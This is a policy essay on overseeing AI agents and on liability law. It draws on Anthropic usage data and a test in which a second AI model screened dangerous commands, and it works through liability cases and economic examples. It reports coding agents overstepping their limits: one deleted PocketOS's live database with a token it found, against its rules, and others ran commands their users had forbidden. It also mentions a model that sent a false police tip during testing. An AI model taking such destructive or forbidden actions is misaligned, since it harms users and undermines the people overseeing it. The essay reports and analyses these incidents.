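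Whether a developer, deployer or user can oversee an AI agent depends on what they see, how fast they can act and what they can reverse. AI companies have begun to publish data on this, and there is older evidence from people who supervise self-driving cars.

### How closely users watch

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked by default for the user's permission before each action, but users could turn this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used it in late 2025 and early 2026. Among people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

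Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving each action to stepping in when something needs correcting.

People mostly interrupted the agent for reasons other than danger. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, and the most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Preventing harm was not among the common reasons listed.

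Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, short enough for someone to watch. But the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

The agent can also stop itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Developers are responsible for training agents to do this, which helps users who aren't watching. But Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments. Alice's agent recognised that it would normally consult her but carried on.

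Later figures suggest that many users pay little attention to individual requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably for harmless routine commands, so a high rate doesn't prove that people were careless. But users rejected 39% of the whole plans that the agent presented for approval. Plans may contain more to disagree with, or people may read them more carefully. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

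### A controlled test of approval requests

The same article describes an experiment on whether people notice a dangerous request. A research firm paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the firm was measuring. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

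Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. This directly supports Shavit and colleagues' warning about frequent requests.

Anthropic gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which a second AI system checks each action before it happens. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. People caught only six of the commands it missed, so using both checks would have stopped 943 commands and let 110 through.

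Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had no project of their own to lose. An engineer whose company depends on a database might read a request to delete it more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, and the testers still missed most of the commands.

The evidence from real use points in the same direction but is weaker. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, so those in auto mode may have been doing different work.

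The programmer Simon Willison agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe, but notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic itself advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems personally. Such reviews are easier if the agent doesn't also ask people about hundreds of trivial changes.

It would therefore be unrealistic to require users to check every action, and a law that demands human oversight may achieve little if a firm complies by imposing that requirement. People are more likely to fulfil a duty to review a plan or to approve a few high-stakes actions.

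### What the companies can see

Anthropic is both the system provider and the developer for Claude Code, but only the developer when another firm builds an agent on its model. It can follow a Claude Code run from start to finish. When other firms' agents use its models, Anthropic can't reliably connect separate requests into one run, and it can't always tell whether an action is real. For example, if an agent orders a financial trade, Anthropic doesn't know whether anyone carries it out.

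The same company therefore sees much more as a system provider than as a developer. This matters because each step of a harmful run can look innocent on its own. An agent that reads a file, finds a password and logs in to an account may be doing its job or breaking into a server.

A system provider can also act before the harm occurs, because its software passes each of the agent's actions on to the tools. Anthropic reports that auto mode stopped an internal agent from shutting down processes across about two thousand groups of running programs. The agent had also prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips.

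Deployers can use such a check without understanding the model. Garner Health, a company with 550 employees, turned auto mode on for all of them through central settings. An administrator can also turn it off for a whole organisation. This supports the earlier reply, made in defence of the deployer view, that even a small firm can control permissions, but it doesn't help a firm whose supplier offers no such setting.

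A developer can fix a fault for all its customers, but only after the run that revealed it. Frontier models are also becoming harder to monitor by reading their written reasoning.

A duty to ask for approval before irreversible actions might be practical because it would rarely interrupt the user. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of 998,481 sampled actions by agents using its models were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73% of the actions seemed to involve a person in some way, but Claude made these estimates and tended to overstate human involvement. Human involvement was less common when the agent's task was complex (67%) than when it was very simple (87%).

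A person or program first has to recognise which actions are irreversible. Customers often get little information about how well a product does this. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 agents that Staufer, Feng and colleagues published in February 2026, found that the companies behind 25 of them disclosed no results from internal safety tests. A careful deployer may be unable to tell which agent is safer before buying one.

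### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The deletion of PocketOS's live database shows how little time there may be to intervene. Jer Crane, the firm's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, a coding product, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On 24 April 2026 it was working in PocketOS's "staging" environment, a separate copy of a system that engineers use for testing.

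When the agent ran into the credential problem, it decided to delete a storage volume at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data. The access token it found was meant for managing PocketOS's web domains, but it also gave access to everything else in the account. The agent sent one command, and Railway's system carried it out without requiring confirmation.

The volume held live data, and its backups seemed to disappear with it. PocketOS's most recent usable backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct the records from payments, calendars and emails.

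Crane wrote his account the day after the deletion, when he was angry with both suppliers and thought the data might be gone for good. Railway later recovered it. In the company's reply, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane about the main events. Their accounts suggest that each party could have done something at a different time:

| Party | Before the run | When the agent sent the command | Afterwards |
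|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (developer) | Train the model to ask before deleting anything | Very little | Retrain the model |
| Cursor's maker (system provider) | Build an approval step for destructive commands | Block the command | Improve the safeguard |
| PocketOS (deployer and user) | Keep the token away from the agent; store backups elsewhere | Refuse, if the agent had to ask | Restore its own backups |
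| Railway (cloud company) | Issue narrower tokens; delay deletions | Hold the command for confirmation | Recover the data |

Anthropic had little chance of stopping this run, because nothing in the command showed that a business depended on the data. Anthropic could have trained the model to check first. Crane says that Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own rules warned the agent against destructive actions.

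Cursor's maker was in a better position, since its product could have required a person to approve the command. Crane says its documentation advertised guardrails against destructive actions. He notes that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a serious bug in another safeguard, after an agent kept running commands its user had forbidden. Crane concludes that written instructions can only advise a model, and that software outside the model has to enforce limits.

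PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach, but only if it had understood what the token could do. Crane says that nothing warned him and that Railway didn't offer narrower tokens. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. PocketOS is easier to fault over its backups, because Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume would delete the backups stored with it, and a firm can keep a recent copy of its data with another company without knowing anything about AI.

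Railway had the simplest remedy. When a customer deleted a volume through its website, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing the data so the customer could change their mind, but it did not apply this delay when a program sent the same command directly.

Railway's staff knew about the difference. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer had deleted the wrong volume in the same way and asked for help on the company's support forum. An employee replied in the thread, *Postgres volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour safeguard applied only to the website.

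Within days of the PocketOS incident, Railway applied the same 48-hour delay to deletions made by programs. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), which announced the change, explains that "a runaway script or an overeager agent" can no longer erase data with one command. The delay also protects customers who delete data by mistake.

If a deletion can be undone for 48 hours, nobody has to notice it within nine seconds. PocketOS would have found out when its service stopped working, and could then have restored the volume. People who could never keep up with the agent while it works can therefore still oversee it. But a delay can't undo every harm, such as the exposure of private documents by Alice's agent.

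Railway was not the agent's developer, deployer or user, so it would have no oversight duty under the first three views, although it could have prevented the loss more easily than any of those parties. The view based on control could include such a duty, since it already covers the precautions that companies like Z should take against other people's agents.

### When a person has to watch a car drive itself

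Carmakers and regulators faced the problem of inattentive supervisors before AI agents existed. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Uber employed her to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency once a crash was imminent, and relied on Vasquez to intervene. The company had also disabled the car's original collision warning and emergency braking.

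Vasquez was looking down towards her phone until about one second before the impact, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The system had detected something in time but could not respond properly, and Vasquez, who could have braked, hadn't noticed.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also described long periods of distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little to counter this tendency. The website Visual Expert finds it surprising that the NTSB still made Vasquez's lapse the main cause, because research shows that people become less vigilant after even short periods of watching a highly automated car. But the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to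 avoid the crash or reduce its force.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports her lawyer's argument that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee. The decision not to prosecute Uber did not settle whether the company owed compensation under respondeat superior.

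### Tesla's three months and the driver's five seconds

A civil jury divided the blame in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S. He was using Autopilot, which can steer and control the car's speed but requires the driver to stay alert. He pressed the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's limit of 45 miles per hour, and reached 62. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

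The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes a Tesla that detected a stop sign, an SUV and a pedestrian but did not warn its driver, McGee, about them. In the three months McGee had owned the car, Tesla had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. Tesla did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

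The order also states that McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds. He admitted he would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had been looking. Tesla could do nothing in those seconds, but it had had three months to respond to his habits.

According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the court allowed the jury to consider two main defects. Drivers could turn on Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, and it arguably did too little to make sure they were paying attention. The provider of an AI agent makes similar choices about where the agent may act and how to make sure that the person responsible for supervising it does so. The provider may also have records like Tesla's. If they show that a user has approved 500 requests in a row, each within a second, the provider can tell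 that approval is no longer working as a safeguard.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who had already settled with the claimants, 67%. Insurance Journal (2026) gives Tesla's share of the compensation as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Dividing compensation by fault limited what Tesla owed, which joint and several liability would not have done, but punitive damages made up most of the $243 million total.

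Tesla (2025) maintains that McGee alone caused the crash. It argues that he overrode the car's safety features and that no car in 2019 would have stopped. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal is pending in the Eleventh Circuit. In July, a coalition of business groups filed a brief asking the court to throw out the verdict (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026). Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) announced a brief on the same day, and argues that the jury had no basis for punishing Tesla when it held the driver primarily responsible.

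### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a person who works with an automated system can end up taking the blame for its failure because they were the nearest human, despite having had only limited control over what it did. Blaming them protects the technology and the company that designed it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

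The criminal case in Tempe is close to what Elish describes. Uber had removed safeguards and made one employee, Vasquez, the last defence against a crash, and only she faced charges. But Vasquez had more control than a typical person in a moral crumple zone, because she could have braked if she had been watching. Her control was still limited, because Uber's design depended on her staying alert for long periods with nothing to do. That increases Uber's share of the blame but does not remove hers.

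*Benavides* fits the idea less well. McGee was pressing the accelerator himself, yet the jury held the manufacturer partly responsible. The results may differ partly because people seeking compensation have good reason to sue a wealthy company, whereas a prosecutor has to prove that a particular defendant committed a crime. Two cases are too few to show how often either outcome occurs.

At PocketOS nobody was supervising the deletion, so there was no approver to blame. If the agent had asked an employee for permission and the employee had clicked "yes" out of habit, the log would show that a human authorised the deletion. In Anthropic's experiment, 910 of the 1,053 testers approved the dangerous command. Each could have looked like the person responsible, especially with a disclaimer like Y's. To judge such an approval fairly, a court would need to know how many other requests the person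 had received that day, whether the screen explained what the command would do, and whether the provider already knew that its users had stopped reading.

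## How each rule affects the incentive to supervise

A company that can notice and stop a harmful action may still decide that doing so costs too much. Railway, for example, extended its 48-hour delay to deletions by programs only after PocketOS had lost its database. Liability can give a firm reason to take such precautions earlier, but how much it spends on them depends on who has to pay for the harm and what the victim must prove.

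### Which precautions are worth their cost

In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help in time to save the barge. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand held that the barge's owner had to bear part of the loss because it should have kept someone aboard during working hours.

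His reasoning produced the Hand formula, under which a precaution is due when it costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing a loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", which is the same idea as Herbosch's "least cost avoider". This requires less of a court than the Hand formula does. To apply the formula to a bank's agent, a judge has to estimate what an approval step would cost and how many false reports it would stop. Under Calabresi's approach, the judge can make the bank pay for the false reports and let the bank work out whether the approval step is worthwhile.

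### A worked example

Suppose that a bank's agent would cause expected harm of 100 a year if nobody supervised it, mostly by reporting innocent people to a fraud database. Each party can take one precaution:

| Precaution | Cost | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Developer checks whether the model invents evidence, and retrains it | 10 | 50 |
| Deployer (the bank) has a clerk review the reports | 20 | 30 |
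| User watches the agent work | 60 | 20 |

The developer's check and the bank's review are worth their cost, but the user's watching is not, so it is best to take only the first two precautions. Together they cost 30 and leave harm of 20, for a total of 50, compared with 100 for doing nothing and 90 for taking all three.

The example assumes that everyone knows these figures and that the three precautions prevent different accidents, so their effects add up. Each party takes its precaution fully or not at all. Victims can't protect themselves, courts make no mistakes, and anyone who is liable can pay. For now, the parties can't make deals with each other. Sole liability and the equal split apply without proof of fault.

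| Rule | Precautions taken | Total cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone liable | Check | 60 | Developer 60 |
| Deployer alone liable | Review | 90 | Deployer 90 |
| User alone liable | None | 100 | User 100 |
| Developer and deployer each pay half | Check | 60 | Developer 35, deployer 25 |
| Separate duties of care | Check and review | 50 | Developer 10, deployer 20, victims 20 |

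The developer can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, and making it solely liable works better than making only the deployer or only the user liable. But the bank then has no reason to review anything, even though its review would also be worth the cost.

An equal split doesn't solve this. The bank would skip its review because it would pay the full cost of 20 but save only 15, with the other half of the benefit going to the developer. For both companies to act, the bank would have to bear more than two-thirds of the losses and the developer more than a fifth. If a court divided losses by how much harm each company could prevent, the developer would bear the larger share, and the bank would still skip its review.

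Separate duties of care produce the best overall result. The developer would owe 50 if it skipped a check that costs 10, and the bank would owe 30 if it skipped a review that costs 20, so both comply. The user has no duty to watch. If a court mistakenly imposed one, she would still pay for 20 of harm rather than spend 60 to prevent it, so she would share the liability without making the agent any safer.

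However, the remaining harm of 20 falls on people such as the plumber, who never chose to deal with the agent.

### Paying another party to take care

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if people can bargain freely and at no cost, they will reach the efficient result no matter whom the law makes liable. In the example, a developer that was solely liable could pay the bank between 20 and 30 to review the reports, which would cover the bank's costs and spare the developer 30 of liability. Under the equal split, a payment between 5 and 15 would be enough. If the user alone were liable, she could pay both companies to act. The total cost would fall to 50 in every case, and the law would affect only who paid it.

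*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch 2025), an economic analysis of the subject, gives two reasons to doubt that the parties would bargain as Coase predicted. Experiments have not adequately confirmed his prediction, and AI systems are so unpredictable that the parties may not know what they are bargaining over. A developer that paid for supervision would also find it hard to check that it was done, because a clerk who approves every report without reading it leaves much the same record as one who reads them all. Ordinary users can't negotiate with a developer at all.

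The plumber isn't part of the bargain either. He doesn't know that an agent will report him, so he can't pay the bank in advance to be careful. Unless the law makes somebody liable to him, the companies have little reason to consider his losses.

### Escaping liability by supervising less

If liability depends on control, a firm can reduce its liability by giving up control. The control test limits this by treating a right to direct the work as control even if the firm never uses it, but a firm can still write its contracts so that it has no such right.

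As a teenager, Taylor Patterson worked at a Domino's in southern California. She said that the assistant manager had sexually harassed her, and she sued both Domino's and the franchisee that ran the shop. Domino's set detailed standards for making and delivering pizzas, but its contract left the hiring, supervision and dismissal of staff to the franchisee. The franchisee's owner, Daniel Poff, testified that a Domino's representative had told him to get rid of the assistant manager.

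In *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* (2014), the California Supreme Court held 4–3 that Domino's was not vicariously liable. A franchisor is liable in such cases only if it has kept or taken on a general right to control matters such as how the franchisee's staff are supervised and disciplined. The majority treated the Domino's representative's remark to Poff, the franchisee, as advice he was free to ignore. On that reasoning, Domino's would have come closer to liability if it had investigated complaints and dismissed offenders itself, although that might have protected Patterson better.

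An AI developer could copy this arrangement by setting technical standards for using its model and leaving all monitoring of runs to its customers. If courts counted monitoring as control, a developer that scanned runs for break-ins would take on a legal risk that a less careful rival avoided.

Alan Sykes argued in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984) that holding employers liable for harm their workers do matters most when the workers can't pay for it. If they can pay, they and their employer can adjust wages and precautions to account for the risk. If they can't, a business that isn't liable avoids part of its true costs and grows too large. An AI agent can't pay, so his argument supports holding some company liable for the harm the agent does.

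In *Beyond Master-Servant* (2005), Jennifer Arlen and Bentley MacLeod criticised the rule that exempts firms from liability for harm caused by their independent contractors. The exemption gives firms a reason to use contractors who can't pay damages and to avoid directing their work, even when direction would prevent accidents. They favoured making firms liable for contractors too.

Publishing a model's weights gives up even more control. Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a developer that hosts its model can log how people use it. If a criminal runs a downloaded copy, the victims may never prove which model helped with the attack. The need to prove causation can therefore reward the riskier way of releasing a model. Negligence law offsets this somewhat, because a court may find that publishing the weights was itself careless.

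Vicarious liability could also encourage a less effective safeguard. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that wants to stop people from misusing its model's hacking skills. It could train the model to refuse suspicious requests or verify customers' identities before giving them access. A developer liable for the model's own "negligence" would have some reason to choose the training even if identity checks would prevent more harm.

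### Judging the control a firm could have kept

One possible solution is to judge a firm by the control it could reasonably have kept, regardless of its contracts. If Company Y could easily have kept the power to halt Alice's agent, it would gain nothing by giving that power up.

The cure is harder to apply to Domino's, which could have kept the power to dismiss any franchise worker. Poff, the franchisee, was nearer to the shop and knew its staff, so central supervision might have cost a great deal and achieved little. A court would have to compare that cost with the harm prevented, as under the Hand formula, to decide whether Domino's should have kept the power. The cure therefore turns a form of vicarious liability into something close to negligence, and claimants would need much the same evidence as in a negligence claim.

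A rule against unreasonably surrendering control is hardest to apply to open weights. A developer can always keep control by not publishing the weights, so a court that ignored the benefits of publication could treat every release as unreasonable. Courts would also judge with hindsight, knowing which power would have prevented the accident.

Comparing a firm with similar firms would make it easier to decide what control it should have kept. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could penalise a developer that causes a catastrophe after failing to use a concrete precaution that a comparable developer was using. Similarly, if most companies that host agents keep logs and a remote stop control, a company without them would have to explain why. The comparison achieves little if the whole industry gives up the same control.

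### Harm that remains after everyone takes care

In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne questions whether negligence is an adequate basis for claims if reasonable care can't remove the risk that agents will harm outsiders. IMDA's group accepted that Alice's case might be an example, because the break-in could have happened even if every company had taken such care.

Strict liability would compensate the victims. As Lior argued, it would also affect how much firms used their agents. Suppose the bank's agent is worth 40 a year to the bank and the developer together. Even with the best precautions it costs 50, so they should not use it. Under separate duties of care they pay only 30 and keep using it, while the victims bear the other 20. Under strict liability the two companies would bear the full 50, so they would stop using it.

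Gabriel Weil, a law professor, relies on a similar argument in a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses. Weil argues that a negligence claim requires a missing precaution, so negligence law doesn't cover the decision to run a dangerous activity if it is run carefully. If a model's harmful behaviour can't be predicted or prevented with current science, there may be no missing precaution.

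Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be negligent. Courts have said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found that AI developers had defended themselves by saying they took reasonable precautions, and he found no case in which one had called a model's dangerous behaviour impossible to predict or prevent. He is probably right about extreme cases, but a jury is less likely to find that a bank was negligent merely because it used a fairly reliable agent too often.

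Strict liability can also discourage useful activity. If the bank's agent catches real fraudsters and so brings benefits of 30 to other banks, it is worth 70 in total and should run. But the two companies receive only 40 of that, so under strict liability they would stop running it. Ramakrishnan treats such benefits to outsiders as a major reason to prefer negligence.

Herbosch agrees that they matter, but otherwise wants stricter liability for developers. He thinks developers should generally pay for harm without proof of fault, unless a deployer made an informed choice to take the risk or much of the benefit goes to other people. When others get much of the benefit, the public could share the cost, for example through compulsory insurance.

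He thinks modest changes to existing law would be enough. Courts could compare an AI system strictly with alternative designs, and these should include using no AI where a person could do the job. Deployers would remain liable for negligence, and he concedes that the Hand formula limits what courts can demand from them.

### One party pays first

Shared strict liability could compensate victims fully and still lead both companies to take the best precautions. Victims could recover all their losses from either the bank or the developer. Between themselves, each company would pay for the harm that its own missing precaution would have prevented, and they would split the rest equally. The bank would then review the reports, because skipping the review would save it 20 but cost it 30. The developer would run its check because skipping it would also cost more than it saved. In total, the developer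 would bear 20, the bank 30 and the victims nothing.

IMDA's group expected that working out what each company owed would take a long time, because the companies' claims against each other would involve complex technical evidence. It suggested that the law could name one company to compensate victims first and then recover the money from the others. The choice of company could depend on which was richer or closer to the victim.

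That choice would matter a great deal if recovering the money were impractical. In the example, the result would then be the same as under sole liability, with a total cost of 90 if the bank paid first and 60 if the developer did. The plumber could identify the bank more easily, but the developer would be the better choice for prevention.

Some members of the group objected that strict liability would treat companies that invest in testing and safeguards no better than companies that don't. This is only partly true, since a company with a safer agent has fewer accidents to pay for. The group also worried that users who never had to pay would become careless.

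### When the malfunction is the evidence

Ramakrishnan proposes a narrower change. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, a claimant could take a negligence case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless, and the jury could find in her favour. The developer could still try to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

Judges already allow similar inferences. Under the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"), a jury may infer negligence from the kind of accident that negligence usually causes.

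Ramakrishnan suggests deciding what counts as a malfunction by asking whether the act would have been a serious crime or an intentional tort if a person had done it. A court could also ask whether the model violated a clear safety expectation of its users or of outsiders. The break-in at Z would meet the first test.

Z would still have to prove causation and show that the developer owed it a duty of care. American tort law often denies compensation for purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan would let courts extend the developer's duty to cover acts that closely resemble serious human wrongdoing, such as a model repeatedly entering somebody's database without permission. That would be a large change, but a smaller one than treating the model as the developer's employee.

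The doctrine would help claimants who can't find an expert witness. Many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them or depend on those companies for access. But claimants would have less reason to search a developer's internal records, a search that can expose dangerous practices. Ramakrishnan expects many claimants to search anyway, because proof of serious wrongdoing can lead to punitive damages.

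### Indemnities and insolvency

Contracts can undo any allocation of liability set by law. Suppose only the developer is liable to victims, but its contract terms require the bank to reimburse it. The bank now bears the losses and reviews the reports, while the developer has no financial reason to run its check. The total cost rises from 60 to 90. If the developer had to reimburse the bank instead, the bank's incentive would weaken.

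IMDA's group expected stronger companies to push liability onto weaker ones under any regime. Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act already limits some disclaimers. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would go further by cancelling contracts that force others to indemnify a frontier developer. It would also make those developers strictly liable and bar them from using liability waivers.

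A developer could respond by raising its prices, but that is less harmful than an indemnity. Once it has charged a fixed price, it keeps whatever it saves by preventing accidents, so it still has a reason to run its check.

Insolvency weakens liability because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose the expected harm of 100 is a 1% chance of losing 10,000, and the bank's review lowers that chance by 0.3 percentage points. A deployer with assets of 5,000 would skip the review because paying 20 for it would reduce the deployer's expected loss by only 15. A legal cap on damages of 5,000 would have the same effect on a much richer company.

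Developers have the same problem with catastrophes. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer worth $5 billion whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% risk, while a better one costs $50 million and leaves a 0.5% risk. The better programme prevents $1 billion of expected harm. Under strict liability, though, it costs the developer an extra $40 million and reduces its expected loss by only $25 million, because the accident would bankrupt it under either programme.

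Negligence gives such a developer a stronger reason to choose the better programme, because it would owe nothing if a jury found it had been careful. But Ramakrishnan warns that under any kind of liability, a developer that expects a ruinous judgment after a disaster may take even greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill on liability for AI products, would let a deployer ask a court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer is available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. A bank that only failed to review its agent's reports would have done neither. The bill would help victims reach a company that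 can pay, but it might give deployers little reason to supervise.

### What insurance can and cannot fix

Compulsory insurance could restore a small deployer's incentive to supervise. If the deployer with assets of 5,000 had to insure against the full loss of 10,000, its review would reduce the insurer's expected payments by 30. If the insurer passed on that saving in a lower premium, the deployer would gain more from the review than the 20 it costs.

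Insurance encourages supervision only if the insurer can tell whether the firm's review is real. If a policy requires approval steps, the firm might comply by having a clerk approve every action without checking it. Conditions such as narrow permissions, secure logs and a delay before deletions are more useful because they are easier to verify. If the premium doesn't depend on supervision, insurance still compensates victims but may make the firm more careless.

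Insurers would also struggle to price a catastrophe that has never happened. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the policy writer Dean Ball notes that there are no good quantitative models of catastrophic AI risk. He suggests that a collective scheme may eventually be necessary, like the federally supported one for American nuclear power. It would ensure that money was available, but each developer would have less to lose from its own mistakes unless its contribution depended on its safety record.

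### Reasons not to investigate

Liability can even discourage a developer from looking for faults. Thorough tests may help it prove that it took care. But the test records may also prove that its model caused the harm, or that the developer knew of the danger and released the model anyway, which can lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying for frontier AI, because the public relies heavily on developers to discover the risks.

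Strict liability would only partly solve the problem. Developers could not avoid liability by pleading ignorance, but evidence that their model caused the harm would become more damaging, because the claimant wouldn't also have to prove carelessness. Developers could also still face punitive damages.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make a liable developer pay extra damages if it failed to discover and disclose the harm, or did not employ independent evaluators. Developers would then risk a larger penalty by not looking for harms. But he doubts that any liability rule can fully remove the problem, and wants laws that require developers to investigate risks and that give independent parties the power to check their work.

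In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now writes that they are emerging.

### Lawsuits instead of rules

The White House has so far preferred liability. On 15 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the "best way to guarantee safety" was to make AI's creators liable for what they build (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). Two weeks later, the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

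This approach lets a company choose the cheapest way to make its agents safe, without waiting for officials who may know less about them. But it depends on courts identifying the right defendant. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects the policy to cause conflicts over who pays.

Members of Congress have proposed ways to fill the gaps. Stanciuc describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. In the worked example, Trahan's approach would ensure that the developer does its check, but the bank would review its agent's reports only if it had a separate reason.

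Ball fears that unrestricted liability could halt the growth of American software, and he complains that lawsuits have "casino dynamics" in which only a few lucky people win large payments. He proposes that AI systems negotiate contracts between developers and business customers, with terms that depend on the risk. A florist might get generous protection from the developer and a hospital much less. Developers that joined the scheme would receive a shield against tort claims.

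This might make it easier for the developer and the bank to bargain. But one of Ball's readers objected that the main problem is the injured outsider who has no contract with anybody. Ball's contracts could include compensation for outsiders, and legislators could set minimum terms. Without minimum terms, the bank and the developer could agree on a cheap contract that left the plumber with nothing, and the shield would stop him from suing the developer.

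Ball also thinks that liability does little to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend not to think about such extreme losses. The administration has begun to ask for some action before a case reaches court. In October, its Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents promptly and repair any harm, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing.

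Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* adds that the task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Such limits would remove one reason not to report. But a developer's lawyers might still advise it to write down as little as possible unless the law also protected the reports from use in private lawsuits.
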